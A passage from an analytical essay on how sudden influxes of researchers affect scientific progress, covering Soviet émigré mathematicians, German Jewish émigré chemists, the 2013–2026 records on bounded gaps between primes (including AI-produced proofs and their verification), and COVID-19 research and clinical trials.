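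Posts are national but journals are largely international, so comparing countries can help separate the effects of competition for posts from those of competition for journal space. Borjas and Doran repeated their analysis for each of 26 countries and measured how much each country's mathematicians published in journals that also carried foreign work. France and China scored the same on this measure, as did Britain and Japan. In France and Britain, which each received more than 70 émigrés, complete overlap with Soviet research on the index of similarity corresponded to a loss of about 0.9 to 1.0 papers a year per mathematician. China received no émigrés and Japan received seven, and their mathematicians showed no such loss.

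These pairs suggest that the presence of the émigrés mattered more than competition from the papers Soviets wrote elsewhere. India is an exception, with an estimated loss of 1.3 papers a year even though it received only eight émigrés and had the same journal score as France and China. Across the ten largest mathematical communities, losses were greater where more émigrés arrived and where journals were more international, although the journal result is statistically significant with only two of the three measures of overlap. Ten countries are too few to determine how much each kind of competition contributed.

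### Whether papers can show progress

If journals printed a fixed number of papers, an influx could not raise the total, so the labour elasticity measured in papers would be zero even if every newcomer proved a great theorem. Progress would show up only in the quality of the papers. Borjas and Doran looked for such progress in citations. Total citations to work by the Americans and émigrés were 3.7 per cent higher than predicted, but the margin of error was larger than the gain. They describe the case for a small net benefit as plausible but weak. Total citations are also limited, because authors list only so many references.

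Some benefits barely show up in either count. In 1990, Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* that a problem had stumped him for 20 years until he asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor whose colleagues at home had done a lot of work on such questions. Solving that problem might produce one paper, which would count the same as a routine paper that nobody reads. Still, when mathematicians lose their posts and stop doing research, the field loses labour, however one counts papers. Even a modest result that a displaced mathematician never proved might have been useful later, because theorems remain true.

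The émigrés also brought knowledge that Americans could have read but mostly had not. English translations of Soviet journals had been available since 1949, but many important results appeared only in untranslated books. After 1990, the share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. Even for Soviet papers published before 1990, the share rose to 40 per cent above its earlier trend. This resembles the backlog of galaxy images, except that here the missing input was contact with people who knew the results. The stock of results that Americans could use therefore rose at the same time as the supply of labour.

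Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, studied the effect of that knowledge and found that research teams grew disproportionately in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest, both in the United States and in other countries. They argue that this happened because, as knowledge grows, each person can master a smaller part of it and so has more to gain from working with others. Their earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), found that citations to earlier Soviet work also rose disproportionately in those subfields.

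This is good evidence that Soviet ideas changed how Western mathematicians worked, but not that mathematics advanced faster. If anything, larger teams strengthen the displacement result. Borjas and Doran gave every author full credit for a joint paper, so a paper by an American and an émigré counts twice in their total. As teams grew in the Soviet subfields, this method would have exaggerated the output of the most exposed Americans, yet their counts still fell.

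### Chemists dismissed in 1933

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university staff. Of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger estimated the émigrés' effect on American patents in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013 draft, published 2014).

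The patent office sorts inventions into technology classes, and academic chemists from Germany and Austria held American patents in 166 of them. Émigrés to the United States had patented in 60 of these classes, and only other German or Austrian chemists in the remaining 106, which served as the comparison. Moser and colleagues counted patents by American inventors in each class from 1920 to 1970 and left out the émigrés' own:

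| American patents per class and year | 1920–1932 | 1933–1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Émigré classes | 149 | 287 | +138 |
| Other classes | 218 | 249 | +30 |

The émigré classes gained 108 more patents a year than the others. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, adjusted for foreign patenting, the age of each technology and agreements between firms to pool patents, which reduced the difference to 75. That is an increase of 31 per cent over the other classes' average of 241 patents a year, which matches the figure in the paper.

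Once in America, the émigrés might have chosen to work in fields that were about to grow anyway. To rule this out, the draft also uses the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, including chemists who never moved to the United States. They could hardly have chosen those fields to suit American industry in the 1940s. This method gives a larger increase, 71 per cent, with a margin of error from about 23 to 118 per cent.

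Moser and colleagues think the simpler estimate may be too low because anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. But many of their yearly estimates lose statistical significance if each class is allowed its own pre-1933 trend, and they acknowledge that the main results may then be too high.

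An effect this large is hard to attribute to 26 people, only 13 of whom patented in the United States, with 157 patents among them. When the estimate accounts for the number of émigré patents in each class, each émigré patent is associated with 4 more American patents a year, or about 150 over the 38 years to 1970. The estimate may reflect a wider migration, since 34 younger chemists also came and patented mostly in the same fields. The gains were also highest in the 1950s and early 1960s, after the Second World War had transformed American industry and research. Comparing classes removes the effects of the war only if it benefited both groups of classes equally.

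### Newcomers to the émigrés' fields

The additional patents did not come from Americans who were already working in these fields. Moser and colleagues followed 210,410 inventors who had patented before 1933 and found that those with more of their patents in émigré classes patented no more than the others afterwards, and by some estimates slightly less.

The gain came from people who were new to the fields. In the émigré classes, the number of Americans patenting in a class for the first time rose from 116 to 179 a year, while in the other classes it fell from 175 to 163. With the same adjustments as before, the émigré classes gained 58 additional entrants a year, or 35 per cent. Three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so most had not moved from another branch of chemistry.

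Some of the newcomers worked directly with the émigrés. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents among them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them without an émigré's name. Part of this rise was inevitable, because nobody could join the group without patenting. But Waldinger's earlier research on the universities the scientists left, which Moser and colleagues summarise, also suggests that training mattered more than having brilliant colleagues. Doctoral students did worse after the dismissals, and departments declined for a long time because they made weaker appointments, but the colleagues who stayed did not become less productive.

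### Why the outcomes differed

The results differ partly because the studies counted different people. Borjas and Doran's total includes the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, but nobody who started later. If Moser and colleagues had left out newcomers in the same way, they would have found no gain either. Both studies found that an influx of outstanding scientists did not make the people already in the field more productive.

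Including younger mathematicians would probably not have made the Soviet case a success, however. Students with an émigré adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but only 3 per cent of students had one. Students whose American advisers had interests similar to the Soviets' published less than before. Borjas and Doran roughly calculated that, averaged over all students, the gain was 0.007 papers a year and the loss was 0.038. In a later study, they found that established American mathematicians also moved away from the Soviets' subjects to avoid competition. The refugee chemists, by contrast, drew growing numbers of Americans into their fields.

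The most likely reason is that chemists could also work in industry. University posts were scarce in the 1930s too, and anti-Semitism made them scarcer for the émigrés. Arnold Weissberger failed to find a university post in Britain, moved to Rochester, and patented for Eastman Kodak. A company can hire more chemists if it expects to sell what they invent, whereas a mathematics department usually has to wait for someone to leave. There is also no limit on the number of patents that can be granted, while journals have limited space. Because both jobs and the measure of output could expand more easily in chemistry, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. But the hiring figures and the moves between departments show that a shortage of jobs limited mathematics, whether or not journal space did too.

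Time may also have mattered. The effect on chemistry took two decades to peak, long enough for the émigrés to train people who then trained others. The mathematicians had less time, but exposed Americans showed little sign of recovering. Their losses were at least as large in 2000–2008 as in the 1990s on two of the three measures of overlap, perhaps because people who leave research rarely return.

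The chemists' case doesn't provide a labour elasticity either. Moser and colleagues identified entrants by their first patents, so anything that raised patenting would also have raised the number of entrants. This means we can't estimate the elasticity by dividing the logarithm of the 31 per cent rise in patents by that of the 35 per cent rise in entrants, which gives 0.9. A real estimate would need a count of the chemists working in each field, including those who patented nothing.

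## Gaps between prime numbers, 2013–2014 and 2026

Counts of papers and citations could not show whether mathematics moved faster after the Soviet émigrés arrived. One problem in number theory has a better measure. Most mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2, as 17 and 19 do, but nobody has proved this "twin prime conjecture". What they have proved is that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most H apart, for some much larger number H. In symbols, with pₙ for the nth prime, they have found upper bounds on

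H₁ = lim inf (pₙ₊₁ − pₙ)

The twin prime conjecture is that H₁ = 2. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* explains that a bound of 246 means at least one of the even gaps from 2 to 246 occurs infinitely often, but doesn't show which.

The best bound fell from 70,000,000 to 246 between May 2013 and April 2014, stayed there for twelve years, and fell again in August and September 2026, when AI systems joined the work. Every record is dated and measured on the same scale. The work needs no instruments, patients or data, although computing power mattered more than one might expect. The main weakness of this case as evidence is reverse causality, since a breakthrough attracted the first influx of people.

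### How a proof produces a number

Every known proof uses a method that Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım devised in the 2000s. It starts with a set of k shifts, such as {0, 2, 6}, and looks for whole numbers n for which at least two of n, n + 2 and n + 6 are prime. The set must be "admissible", meaning that for every prime p the shifts miss at least one remainder on division by p. The set {0, 2, 4} fails because its members leave all three remainders on division by 3, so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3.

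The proof gives every n between x and 2x a non-negative weight, which is largest where the k shifted numbers have few small factors. If the weighted average number of primes among the k numbers exceeds 1, some n must give at least two primes. If this happens for arbitrarily large x, there are infinitely many such n, and H₁ is at most the width of the set. A set of fewer shifts can be narrower, so the aim is to make the argument work with as few shifts as possible. Fifty shifts fit into a width of 246, and 40 fit into 186.

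Calculating the average requires knowing how evenly the primes are spread over the possible remainders after division by larger and larger numbers. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, from the 1960s, guarantees an even spread on average for divisors up to about the square root of x. In 2013 Yitang Zhang extended the range slightly beyond the square root for divisors that have only small prime factors, which gave the first finite bound.

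### From 70,000,000 to 246

Within a week of the release of Zhang's paper, other mathematicians were improving his figure. On 4 June Terence Tao proposed a joint project on his blog, in which anyone could take part. The record table in the Polymath8 project's *Bounded gaps between primes* shows who improved what, almost day by day. These are its main steps, with the final bound added:

| Date | Bound | Shifts needed | Source of the gain |
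|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2013 | 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 | Zhang's new estimate |
| 30 May | 57,554,086 | 3,500,000 | narrower set of shifts |
| 2 June | 13,008,612 | 866,605 | better bound on one quantity in Zhang's proof |
| 3 June | 4,802,222 | 341,640 | less wasteful argument for finding two primes |
| 5 June | 387,974 | 34,429 | best cutoff for the weights |
| 18 June | 60,740 | 6,329 | sharper version of Zhang's estimate |
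| 21 June | 12,042 | 1,470 | sharper estimate and a new form of the sieve |
| 27 July | 4,680 | 632 | further sharpening |
| 19 November | 600 | 105 | Maynard's new weights |
| April 2014 | 246 | 50 | tuning of Maynard's weights |

The table credits 23 people between 21 May and 27 July, some under pseudonyms. That is a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who checked a calculation or suggested something that failed. We don't know how many people worked on the problem before Zhang, so we can't calculate how much the labour increased and compare that with the fall in the bound.

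Most of the steps up to July improved parts of an existing proof, and they varied enormously in value. On 5 June a better cutoff reduced the number of shifts from 341,640 to 34,429, a factor of ten. Over that day and the next, participants searched for narrower sets of 34,429 shifts and improved the width eight times in a row, from 397,110 to 387,904, a total reduction of 2.3 per cent. Counting records instead of measuring their size would therefore wrongly rank these searches above the better cutoff.

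Earlier proofs had built the weight from the divisors of the product of all k numbers, but James Maynard's weights could treat each number's divisors separately. Tao independently found much the same method at about the same time. The new weights worked so much better that Maynard could use the old Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem instead of Zhang's estimate. He reduced the bound from 4,680 to 600, which is nearly three halvings. The second phase of the joint project then took about five months to achieve another 1.3 halvings.

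The proof of 246 therefore uses none of the estimates that the project sharpened over the summer of 2013. Most of that work became relevant to the record again only in 2026, though in the meantime it helped with bounds on groups of three or more primes.

### Why the record stood for twelve years

Maynard's method turns the choice of weights into an optimisation problem. The best possible score for k shifts is called M_k, and the proof works if it exceeds 4. M_k rises slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of k. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) lists the scores that the joint project reached in 2014: 3.936 for 50 shifts, 3.986 for 53 and 4.002 for 54. The plain method therefore needed 54 shifts, and a trick for admitting slightly larger divisors reduced this to 50.

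More tuning would have gained very little. Lewulis tried a new family of weights and scored 3.937, 3.990 and 4.007 for the same three values of k. The score for 53 shifts improved by a tenth of one per cent and was still below 4.

A better theorem about primes would have lowered the bound on H₁ much more. Proving the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which says that primes spread evenly for divisors almost as large as x, would lower the threshold from 4 to 2. Five shifts score about 2.007, and {0, 2, 6, 8, 12} is admissible, so H₁ would be at most 12. Even a stronger form of the conjecture gives only 6. Progress was limited by what was known about how primes are distributed, and more people working on the weights could not make up for that.

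Zhang's estimate supplied some of that knowledge, but Stadlmann (2026) explains in *Bounded gaps between primes* that the 2014 project could use it only by excluding every divisor with a large prime factor. The larger divisors are more useful than the excluded ones in a search for three or more primes close together, but less useful in a search for two, so the project left the larger divisors out of the two-prime search.

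Julia Stadlmann found a way to keep both. Her weights use all divisors up to the old limit and, in a thin region beyond it, only those in which large prime factors make up a limited part. Existing estimates did not cover the resulting combinations, so she proved new versions of them. She then had to integrate polynomials in 49 variables over an awkward region. Standard software took ten minutes or more with only ten variables, and the time seemed to grow exponentially. She rewrote the integrals as recursions and matrix multiplications, but the calculation could still take days.

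According to OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*, the 2014 project had already proposed part of the answer, which was to enlarge the set of divisors by using a weaker restriction. It had also pointed out how hard the integrals would be for about 50 shifts. The barrier was therefore partly a missing theorem and partly something like a backlog, a long, unpleasant calculation that nobody had done.

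### Seven manuscripts in six days

Stadlmann had worked on the problem for about two years, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), a Polish news report. She released her proof of 240 on 31 August 2026, partly because of reports that OpenAI might be working on something similar. The proof reduced the number of shifts from 50 to 49, the smallest improvement possible, and she described it as a "proof of concept" limited by time and computing resources. She expected the method to yield further improvements, since she had used polynomials of degree at most 21, while the 2014 project had needed degree 27 for a weaker result. She disclosed no use of AI.

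The next day Shiva Kintali claimed a bound of 236. He had directed Claude, ChatGPT and two open-weight models in developing the proof, had another AI system write the code, and checked the work himself. On 2 September Hanxin Zhang published a proof of 240 that he attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems for proving theorems, claimed a bound of 212 on 3 September. In *A new bound for small gaps between primes*, Charton, Hong and colleagues credit Stadlmann with the analytic ideas. They kept more of the detail in her estimates, searched for better parameters on a computing cluster, and got the argument to work with 45 shifts, at a score of 4.004. Chip.pl reports that this took three days, and that mathematicians think Stadlmann could have got close to 212 with more time and computing power. The improvement was therefore mainly tuning, although the tuning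 included real mathematics.

It also took a lot of human labour. The paper has nine authors, who thank 35 other people. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues, lists 42 contributors to a related effort to put the mathematics into a form that computers can check, and marks only eight as mathematical contributors. Both groups are larger than the 23 people named in the 2013 table. Three days of work with a cluster and a few dozen people hardly measures what an AI system can do alone, and one can't tell how much of the gain came from computing power.

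OpenAI released its proof of 186 a few hours after Axiom's, according to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI attributes the proof to its model GPT-6 Astra. The paper is dated 30 August, a day before Stadlmann's, and describes her result as independent and concurrent. But it relies on estimates from an earlier paper of hers and on estimates the joint project sharpened in 2013.

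The new idea in OpenAI's proof lets those estimates handle more divisors. The estimates need numbers that can be split into factors of almost any chosen size. The number 94 fails because its divisors are 1, 2, 47 and 94, with none between 2 and 47. But when the calculation combines 94 with 30, it gets their least common multiple, 1,410, which also has the small factors of 30, and each divisor of 1,410 is at most twice the one before it. The proof sets separate conditions on the two numbers that guarantee a suitable combination, even if one of them has a fairly large prime factor. With the additional divisors, 40 shifts are enough. This idea is more than a search for parameters, but it departs less from earlier methods than Maynard's weights did.

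Two more manuscripts followed on 4 September. Song and Yue (2026), in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, claimed a bound of 236, which was already out of date. Sharifi (2026), in *Prime gaps at most 182*, reports a further improvement by GPT-6 Astra, which he had prompted. Counting from the date on OpenAI's paper, seven manuscripts had appeared in six days, and the lowest claim, if right, supersedes all the others. In June 2013, participants posted partial results on a shared page, and others could build on them the same afternoon. The groups of 2026 mostly worked separately, which is one reason to expect a higher duplication loss.

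### How far the new bounds have been checked

A record is worth measuring only if its proof is correct. MathWorld compared the status of five of the claims on 7 September 2026. Two of the five use Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof from stated assumptions.

| Bound | Source | Disclosed role of AI | What computers had checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Stadlmann | none | the matrix computation |
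| 240 | Hanxin Zhang | proof by GPT-5.6 Sol | the finite calculations |
| 236 | Kintali | several systems, under his direction | the finite calculations |
| 212 | Charton and colleagues | Lean certificate by AxiomProver | the deduction, assuming the estimates on primes and the final score |
| 186 | OpenAI | proof by GPT-6 Astra | the deduction, assuming two known estimates and separately checked numerical bounds |

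Axiom's certificate assumes all five of the estimates that contain the analytic difficulty, so it would not detect an error in one of them. OpenAI's assumes much less, because the two estimates are established results about sums over finite fields and a separate program verifies the numerical bounds. The strongest of the five claims therefore appears to have the most thorough computer check as well. But neither Lean proof covers the whole theorem, and according to MathWorld, no independent verification of any complete new bound was known at that date.

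Haste led to small inconsistencies in both papers. The Axiom draft gives one set of values for its two main parameters in a table and a different set in the explanation below it. Both sets lead to the same total in the relevant inequality, so the mismatch looks like text left over from an earlier version. Stadlmann's paper gives the degree of her polynomials as 21 in one place and 19 in another. Such slips are common in first drafts and don't make a theorem false, but they show that the papers still needed careful checking.

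In October Lewulis wrote that Stadlmann had "established" 240 and described the lower figures as claims in preprints. If his caution is right, the progress confirmed so far from 2026 is a reduction in the bound from 246 to 240, and the AI systems contributed one independent proof of the new bound.

### Which scale to use

If the 186 holds, the size of the 2026 burst depends almost entirely on how one measures it. A natural choice for a number that has fallen from millions to hundreds is to count how often it has halved:

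| Period | Bound | Halvings | Halvings per week | Share of the distance to 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May–27 July 2013 | 70,000,000 to 4,680 | 13.9 | 1.3 | 99.99% |
| July 2013–April 2014 | 4,680 to 246 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 95% |
| April 2014–August 2026 | 246 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 31 August–3 September 2026 | 246 to 186 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 25% |

The AI systems and Stadlmann together achieved about a thirty-fifth as many halvings as the first crowd did in ten weeks, but their rate per week was nearly as high. Their speed-up factor over the previous twelve years is infinite, because there was no progress in that period.

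Stadlmann's work brought 0.036 halvings of the bound in two years, and the step from 240 to 186 brought 0.37 in three days. Converting both to yearly rates gives an absurd speedup of about 2,500-fold, even though the numbers are correct. The calculation assumes the three-day pace could continue for years, and it ignores how much of the three days' work rested on results that others had spent years producing.

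Halvings are not a good measure of difficulty either. In June 2013, two days of searching for narrower sets reduced the bound by almost the same percentage as Stadlmann's step from 246 to 240, which took a new idea and new theorems. By 2014, mathematicians had completed 18 of the 25 halvings needed to get from 70,000,000 to 2. Number theorists would not call that nearly three quarters of the way to the twin prime conjecture, because the known methods cannot get below 6 even with the help of unproven conjectures.

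H₂ is the corresponding number for three consecutive primes, the width into which infinitely many such triples fit. The 2014 project left the bound at 398,130, and Stadlmann lowered it to 396,504 in a 2025 paper. In October 2026 Lewulis proved a bound of 31,140, and he cites a preprint by Annanay Kapila that claims 20,370. If that claim holds, the bound halved 4.3 times within weeks, ten times as many halvings as for pairs of primes.

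The reason seems to be that there was much more room for improvement. Lewulis's weights are products of functions of one variable, so a standard technique, the Laplace transform, turns the integral over all k variables into an integral over one. This keeps the calculation manageable even for 607 million shifts. His weights beat the 2014 scores by 0.001 at 50 shifts, but by 0.11 at 100. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested using the transform, he says, and AI systems helped him write several of the programs. A record can stand for a decade because a method is exhausted, as with pairs, or because few people have tried hard to improve it, as probably happened with triples, and extra labour helps far more in the second case.

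### Tuning an idea and finding one

In all three bursts, someone found an idea and others quickly made the improvements it allowed. Work on Zhang's estimate took ten weeks, work on Maynard's weights took about five months, and Axiom tuned Stadlmann's method in three days. The gains available in 2026 were smaller, so these times aren't strictly comparable, but the tuning phase appears to have become much shorter.

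If that were all AI systems could do, they would hardly affect the long-run pace. Suppose a cycle consists of the five months people spent tuning Maynard's weights and the 12.4 years they then waited for the next idea. A machine that did the tuning instantly would shorten the cycle by 3 per cent. Amdahl's law applies again here, because the machine wouldn't shorten the wait.

OpenAI's result is the main evidence that the wait could get shorter too. If GPT-6 Astra found its conditions on divisors without knowing of Stadlmann's new method, as the paper's dates suggest, then it independently broke a twelve-year barrier. Chip.pl reports that the company had been working on how large the gaps between primes can be before it used the model to study small gaps. Spektrum's *KI-Modell findet die größten Lücken zwischen Primzahlen* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had also considerably improved the estimate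 for large gaps. However, the estimates that the proof combines were already in print, and the 2014 project had suggested using the weaker restriction. Astra may have been the first to finish difficult work that experts already knew about. That ability is valuable, but it works best where earlier researchers have left such work unfinished.

### Other mathematics by AI systems

The prime-gap problem was unusually suitable for AI systems because it has a numerical target, a proof with many adjustable parts, and calculations that a computer can check. But AI had also succeeded on a different kind of problem earlier in the year. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the number of pairs of points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so the model was not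 extending a record that people were already trying to beat.

According to ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians*, Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found interesting in itself. Within days, the mathematician Will Sawin improved the AI's result by following the same line of reasoning. His version reportedly starts to beat the old arrangements only at around 10^2,000,000 points, which is too many for any practical use but enough to refute the conjecture.

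It is hard to tell from such successes how often AI systems fail. In the same week, a team at Google DeepMind resolved nine lesser problems that Erdős had left open, but their success rate depends on how many others they tried. On FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, a run with a fixed budget solved 2, or about 3 per cent. This figure is closer to a base rate than a list of successes is, though it probably understates what is possible, because a fixed budget excludes the long and expensive attempts that may lie behind the famous results.

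The claims became larger in the autumn. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* reports that OpenAI claimed a solution to one of seven problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. In October the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If most of the manuscripts are correct, prime gaps will look like a small early example by comparison. But a count of manuscripts has the same faults as a count of papers, and it doesn't show how many problems the model attempted.

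Checking could become the bottleneck. If a specialist needed two weeks to read each manuscript, 722 manuscripts would take about 28 years of full-time work. Lean can shorten this considerably, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that its assumptions are acceptable. The prime-gap burst produced only seven manuscripts, and a month later a specialist was still treating most of the results as unverified claims.

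### Tao's concerns

Tao, who had led the work of 2013 and 2014, was uneasy about what happened in September. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* summarises a post by Tao describing how several AI companies announced numerically stronger results days after Stadlmann, a young mathematician, published hers. He was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated", but he feared for the future of his discipline. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on the social network Mastodon, linked to Tao's post and agreed that the episode was an "unedifying spectacle".

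The concern is partly about credit. If Stadlmann had waited a week to look for a stronger bound, her two years of work might have appeared as a weaker version of a company's result. Instead, she published the smallest possible improvement and described a method she might otherwise have taken further herself. Mathematicians who expect the same to happen to them may publish sooner and in less finished form, or say less about what they are working on. Saying less would be especially damaging because the field's best-documented burst of progress depended on people posting half-finished ideas in public.

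The article in Mint mainly argues that AI threatens to automate the work through which people learn a profession. In mathematics, much of that work consists of problems hard enough to teach a young researcher something but not so hard that she will probably fail, such as improving a known bound. If companies take over these problems, or if students merely expect them to, fewer people may learn enough to find an idea like Maynard's. The Soviet case suggests that this kind of displacement can last. For now it remains a fear, because one week in September is far too short to show whether anybody has changed subject or given up.

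## Scientists who turned to COVID-19 in 2020

In 2020, hundreds of thousands of researchers started working on COVID-19 because people were dying of it, at a time when nobody knew how much progress was possible. Reverse causality is therefore a smaller problem here than in most of the earlier cases. The mathematicians who improved the bounds on prime gaps in 2013, for example, came because somebody had just made a breakthrough. The COVID-19 influx was also far larger than the migrations of Soviet mathematicians and German chemists, and it took months rather than years. But the case clearly fails one of the four tests for a clean comparison, because money and data increased along with labour.

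### How many came, and from where

*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2021) found 720,801 authors on almost 211,000 COVID-19 publications listed by 1 August 2021 in Scopus, a database of scientific publications. Half of them (360,005) were established authors with at least five full papers in their careers.

In 2020 alone, 245,222 established authors published on COVID-19 for the first time. That is nearly 14 times the highest yearly number for any of five other diseases, which was 17,968 for HIV/AIDS in 2016. The comparison is a little unfair, because everyone who wrote about a new disease was new to it. The COVID-19 figure is still 4.5 times the total number of people who published on HIV/AIDS in its busiest year, which was 54,409, including those who had published on it before.

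Of the established authors who published on COVID-19, 58 per cent worked in clinical medicine. About a third of all virologists published on it, as did 37 per cent of specialists in emergency and critical care, but only 1.7 per cent of physicists and astronomers. The most cited 2 per cent of scientists in each subfield were twice as likely to publish on it as established authors in general (18.7 per cent against 9.3), so the influx did not consist mainly of scientists who had little other work to do.

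A count of authors still exaggerates the labour, because someone who signed one letter to a journal counts as much as someone who worked on the disease full time. Only 9,809 people had ten or more publications on COVID-19, and just over half of the publications on the disease were research articles. The most prolific scientist published 217 items, of which nine were full papers. COVID-19 authors made up 7.4 per cent of everyone who published in the period, but only 3.7 per cent of publications were about COVID-19. The lower figure is probably closer to the share of scientists' time that went to the disease.

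We can't calculate a labour factor from this without knowing how many people would otherwise have studied coronaviruses. As a rough guide to scale, the established authors outnumbered all the virologists in the database by more than 11 to 1. Ioannidis and colleagues also could not tell whether people had dropped their previous research or added COVID-19 to it. If people dropped it, other fields lost labour, although lockdowns had suspended some of that research anyway.

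### The pivot penalty

Researchers who move to a new subject may be less productive there than in their old one. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The pivot penalty in research*, using about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020 and more than a million American patents. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with those its author had cited before. They measured how far the author had moved, the "pivot", as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of references. The pivot is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the author cites none of the same journals. Someone who used to cite two journals equally and now cites only one of them has a pivot of 0.29.

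Hill and colleagues found that papers with the smallest pivots had a 7.4 per cent chance of being among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent for those with the largest pivots. They found this decline in nearly every field, and it has become steeper over the past five decades. It also held for scientists who moved into COVID-19 research.

By that measure, a paper far from its author's expertise is worth about 30 per cent of one close to it. Ioannidis and colleagues found that 28 per cent of authors published their COVID-19 research mainly outside the three subfields in which they had published most. If the full penalty applied to those authors and none applied to the rest, the influx was worth about 80 per cent as much as the same number of researchers working close to their expertise. The true loss could be larger, because shorter moves also carry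 a penalty, or smaller, because specialists may fail to cite good work by people they don't know.

Some scientists came from very distant fields. For example, an expert on solar cells published on the epidemiology of COVID-19 among healthcare workers. Ioannidis and colleagues worry that newcomers' mistakes could get through peer review, because many of the reviewers were also newcomers. They did not assess the papers' quality themselves, but they cite many surveys that did, and conclude that a large part of the literature, perhaps most of it, may be of low quality. A penalty of 20 per cent would not explain so much low-quality work. In drug research, at least, the larger problem was a shortage of something other than expertise.

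### Too many trials for the patients

Doctors test whether a drug saves lives by giving it to a randomly chosen group of patients and comparing their deaths with those in a similar group that does not receive it. Small trials can detect only very large effects. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, if 30 per cent of untreated patients die, a trial needs 540 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths by a quarter. If only 10 per cent die, it needs 2,005 in each group. Among the randomised trials registered by 3 April 2020, the median planned group size was 134 patients.

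Another review, *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials*, reports a median enrolment target of 100 participants per trial. If 50 patients were in each group and 30 per cent of untreated patients died, a trial of that size would have about a 14 per cent chance of detecting the same drug's effect.

Many of the trials also overlapped. By 8 June 2020, the American registry listed 562 randomised trials on COVID-19, and 132 of them tested chloroquine or its relative hydroxychloroquine, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*. This duplication risked false positives as well as wasted effort. If a drug does nothing and 132 teams each test it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about three of them will find by chance that it helps.

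Large collaborations could run short of patients too. *External control arms* describes a trial of the antiviral remdesivir that enrolled 596 patients at 105 hospitals, fewer than six per hospital, and divided them into three groups. Patients who took the drug for five days did somewhat better than those who received standard care, but patients who took it for ten days did not. There is no obvious reason why a longer course would help less, and the benefit of the five-day course was of "uncertain clinical importance".

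On 29 September 2020, Janet Woodcock, who was leading the American government's work on COVID-19 treatments, said that officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected only about 6 per cent of trial arms to yield data that anyone could act on (Sutter, 2020, *COVID-19 Should Force ‘Soul Searching’ Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*). An arm is a group of patients who all receive the same treatment. Many trials were not randomised, and many others were too small or could not find enough patients. Woodcock (2021), in *Re-evaluating clinical trials to ensure their effective progress*, added that an FDA assessment of trials worldwide had found many small trials testing similar treatments on similar patients.

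If 10,000 patients are available and a reliable answer takes 1,080 of them, researchers can get nine answers, however many researchers there are. Once there are enough people to run nine trials, adding more doesn't speed up progress, so the labour elasticity is zero. It can even be negative, because each extra team that starts its own trial takes patients from the others. A hundred trials with 100 patients each would use up all 10,000 and might not produce a single reliable answer. Researchers can combine small trials afterwards, but only if the trials were randomised and measured the same outcomes.

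Although many people had COVID-19, trials were short of patients they could reach. Woodcock called the situation "starvation in the midst of plenty": trials competed for patients at major medical centres, while people who fell ill elsewhere had no trial to join. Nurses and doctors with time to enrol patients were also scarce. A physicist who turned to modelling the epidemic could not supply the patients or the staff time.

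### The RECOVERY trial

British researchers avoided much of this with RECOVERY, a single large trial that the University of Oxford coordinated. It began recruiting on 19 March 2020, nine days after the researchers submitted their plan. At first, it randomly assigned hospital patients to one of four drugs or to usual care alone. Because the drugs shared one usual-care group, each new drug needed only one new group of patients rather than two, and the researchers could drop or add a drug without starting a new trial.

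The design also took up very little of hospital staff's time. According to *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025), staff trained themselves in 20 minutes and gave patients a three-page leaflet. They filled in one electronic page when a patient joined and another when the patient died or left hospital, or after 28 days if that came first. The researchers got most of the remaining information from more than 40 national datasets, linked through each patient's National Health Service number. Little of this was new, because the design was modelled on a 1980s trial of heart-attack treatments.

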